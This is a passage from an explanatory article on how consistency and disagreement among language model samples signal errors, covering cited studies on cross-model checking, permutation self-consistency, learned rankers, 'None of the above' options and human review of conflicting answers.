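Pairing models from different families hardly helped. In one version of the test, which used the models' internal activity, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. But *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on general-knowledge questions, a model of the same size from another family could detect errors as well as a much stronger one. Both findings can hold because a second model can be good at ranking answers by how doubtful they are and still share many errors with the first.

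Consistency can be a useful measure of quality until someone optimizes for it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to a range of forecasters and found that the more consistent ones were also more accurate. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to remove contradictions. It improved on the checks they had optimized for but not on the others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this when they prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite question. Its rate of large consistency violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite events but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrased questions.

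### Repairs and their costs

The first fix is to draw every sample in a separate context, so that no answer can influence the next. The developer then pays to process the whole question for each sample, though the samples can run in parallel. If the question is multiple choice, the program should change the order of the options between samples and count answers by their content instead of their letter, as in the swap test.

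When a model has to compare its own samples, the developer can shuffle them and ask again. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, call this permutation self-consistency. The model ranks the same list many times, with the items shuffled randomly each time, and a program finds the ranking that disagrees least with all the model's rankings. With 20 orders, the correlation between GPT-4's ranking of arithmetic expressions and the true one rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Five orders gave about two thirds of the benefit on average. The tests covered sorting tasks and ranking search results, not choosing between a model's own answers.

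Two conflicting answers can appear in only two orders, so in this case the method amounts to running the swap test and averaging the results. If the average shows no preference, the answers tie. If the model prefers the wrong answer in both orders, averaging won't help.

Learned rankers use more information than the number of votes. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small program to score each answer on five features, including its length, its share of the votes and how similar the reasoning behind it was across samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the ranker did better with 18 samples than voting did with 99. The ranker needs a training set with known answers, and it may not work on other kinds of question. When Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on one set of mathematics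 problems, it didn't improve results on other test sets. Weighting votes by the model's confidence was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test set.

None of these methods can find the right answer if it isn't among the samples. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, therefore added "None of the above" to the options when PaLM 2 chose among four of its own answers. They still selected the highest-scoring of the four answers, but used the probability the model gave to "None of the above" as a measure of doubt. Accuracy stayed at about 58%, but the AUROC for telling right picks from wrong ones rose from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.73. A developer could use such a score to decide when the system should say "I don't know".

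The system can also report the conflict to a person instead of having the model resolve it. The person would see that the model answered 15 June in six runs and 3 July in four, without a rationale that makes one date sound certain. This takes the person's time, and how much it helps depends on how many errors show up as disagreement. On Ku's questions, GPT-5's five answers differed on about 75 questions, but the majority answer was wrong on only about 10 of all 1,037. Someone who checked all 75 would find at most about 10 errors that voting had missed.

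On harder questions, disagreement is a better warning, but it still misses many errors. Ding's figures imply that GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 65% of the GPQA entries where its agreement was below 80%. Sending all of those to a person would uncover about 29% of its errors. The other 71% were on entries where agreement was 80% or higher, so the person should also check a random sample of those entries.
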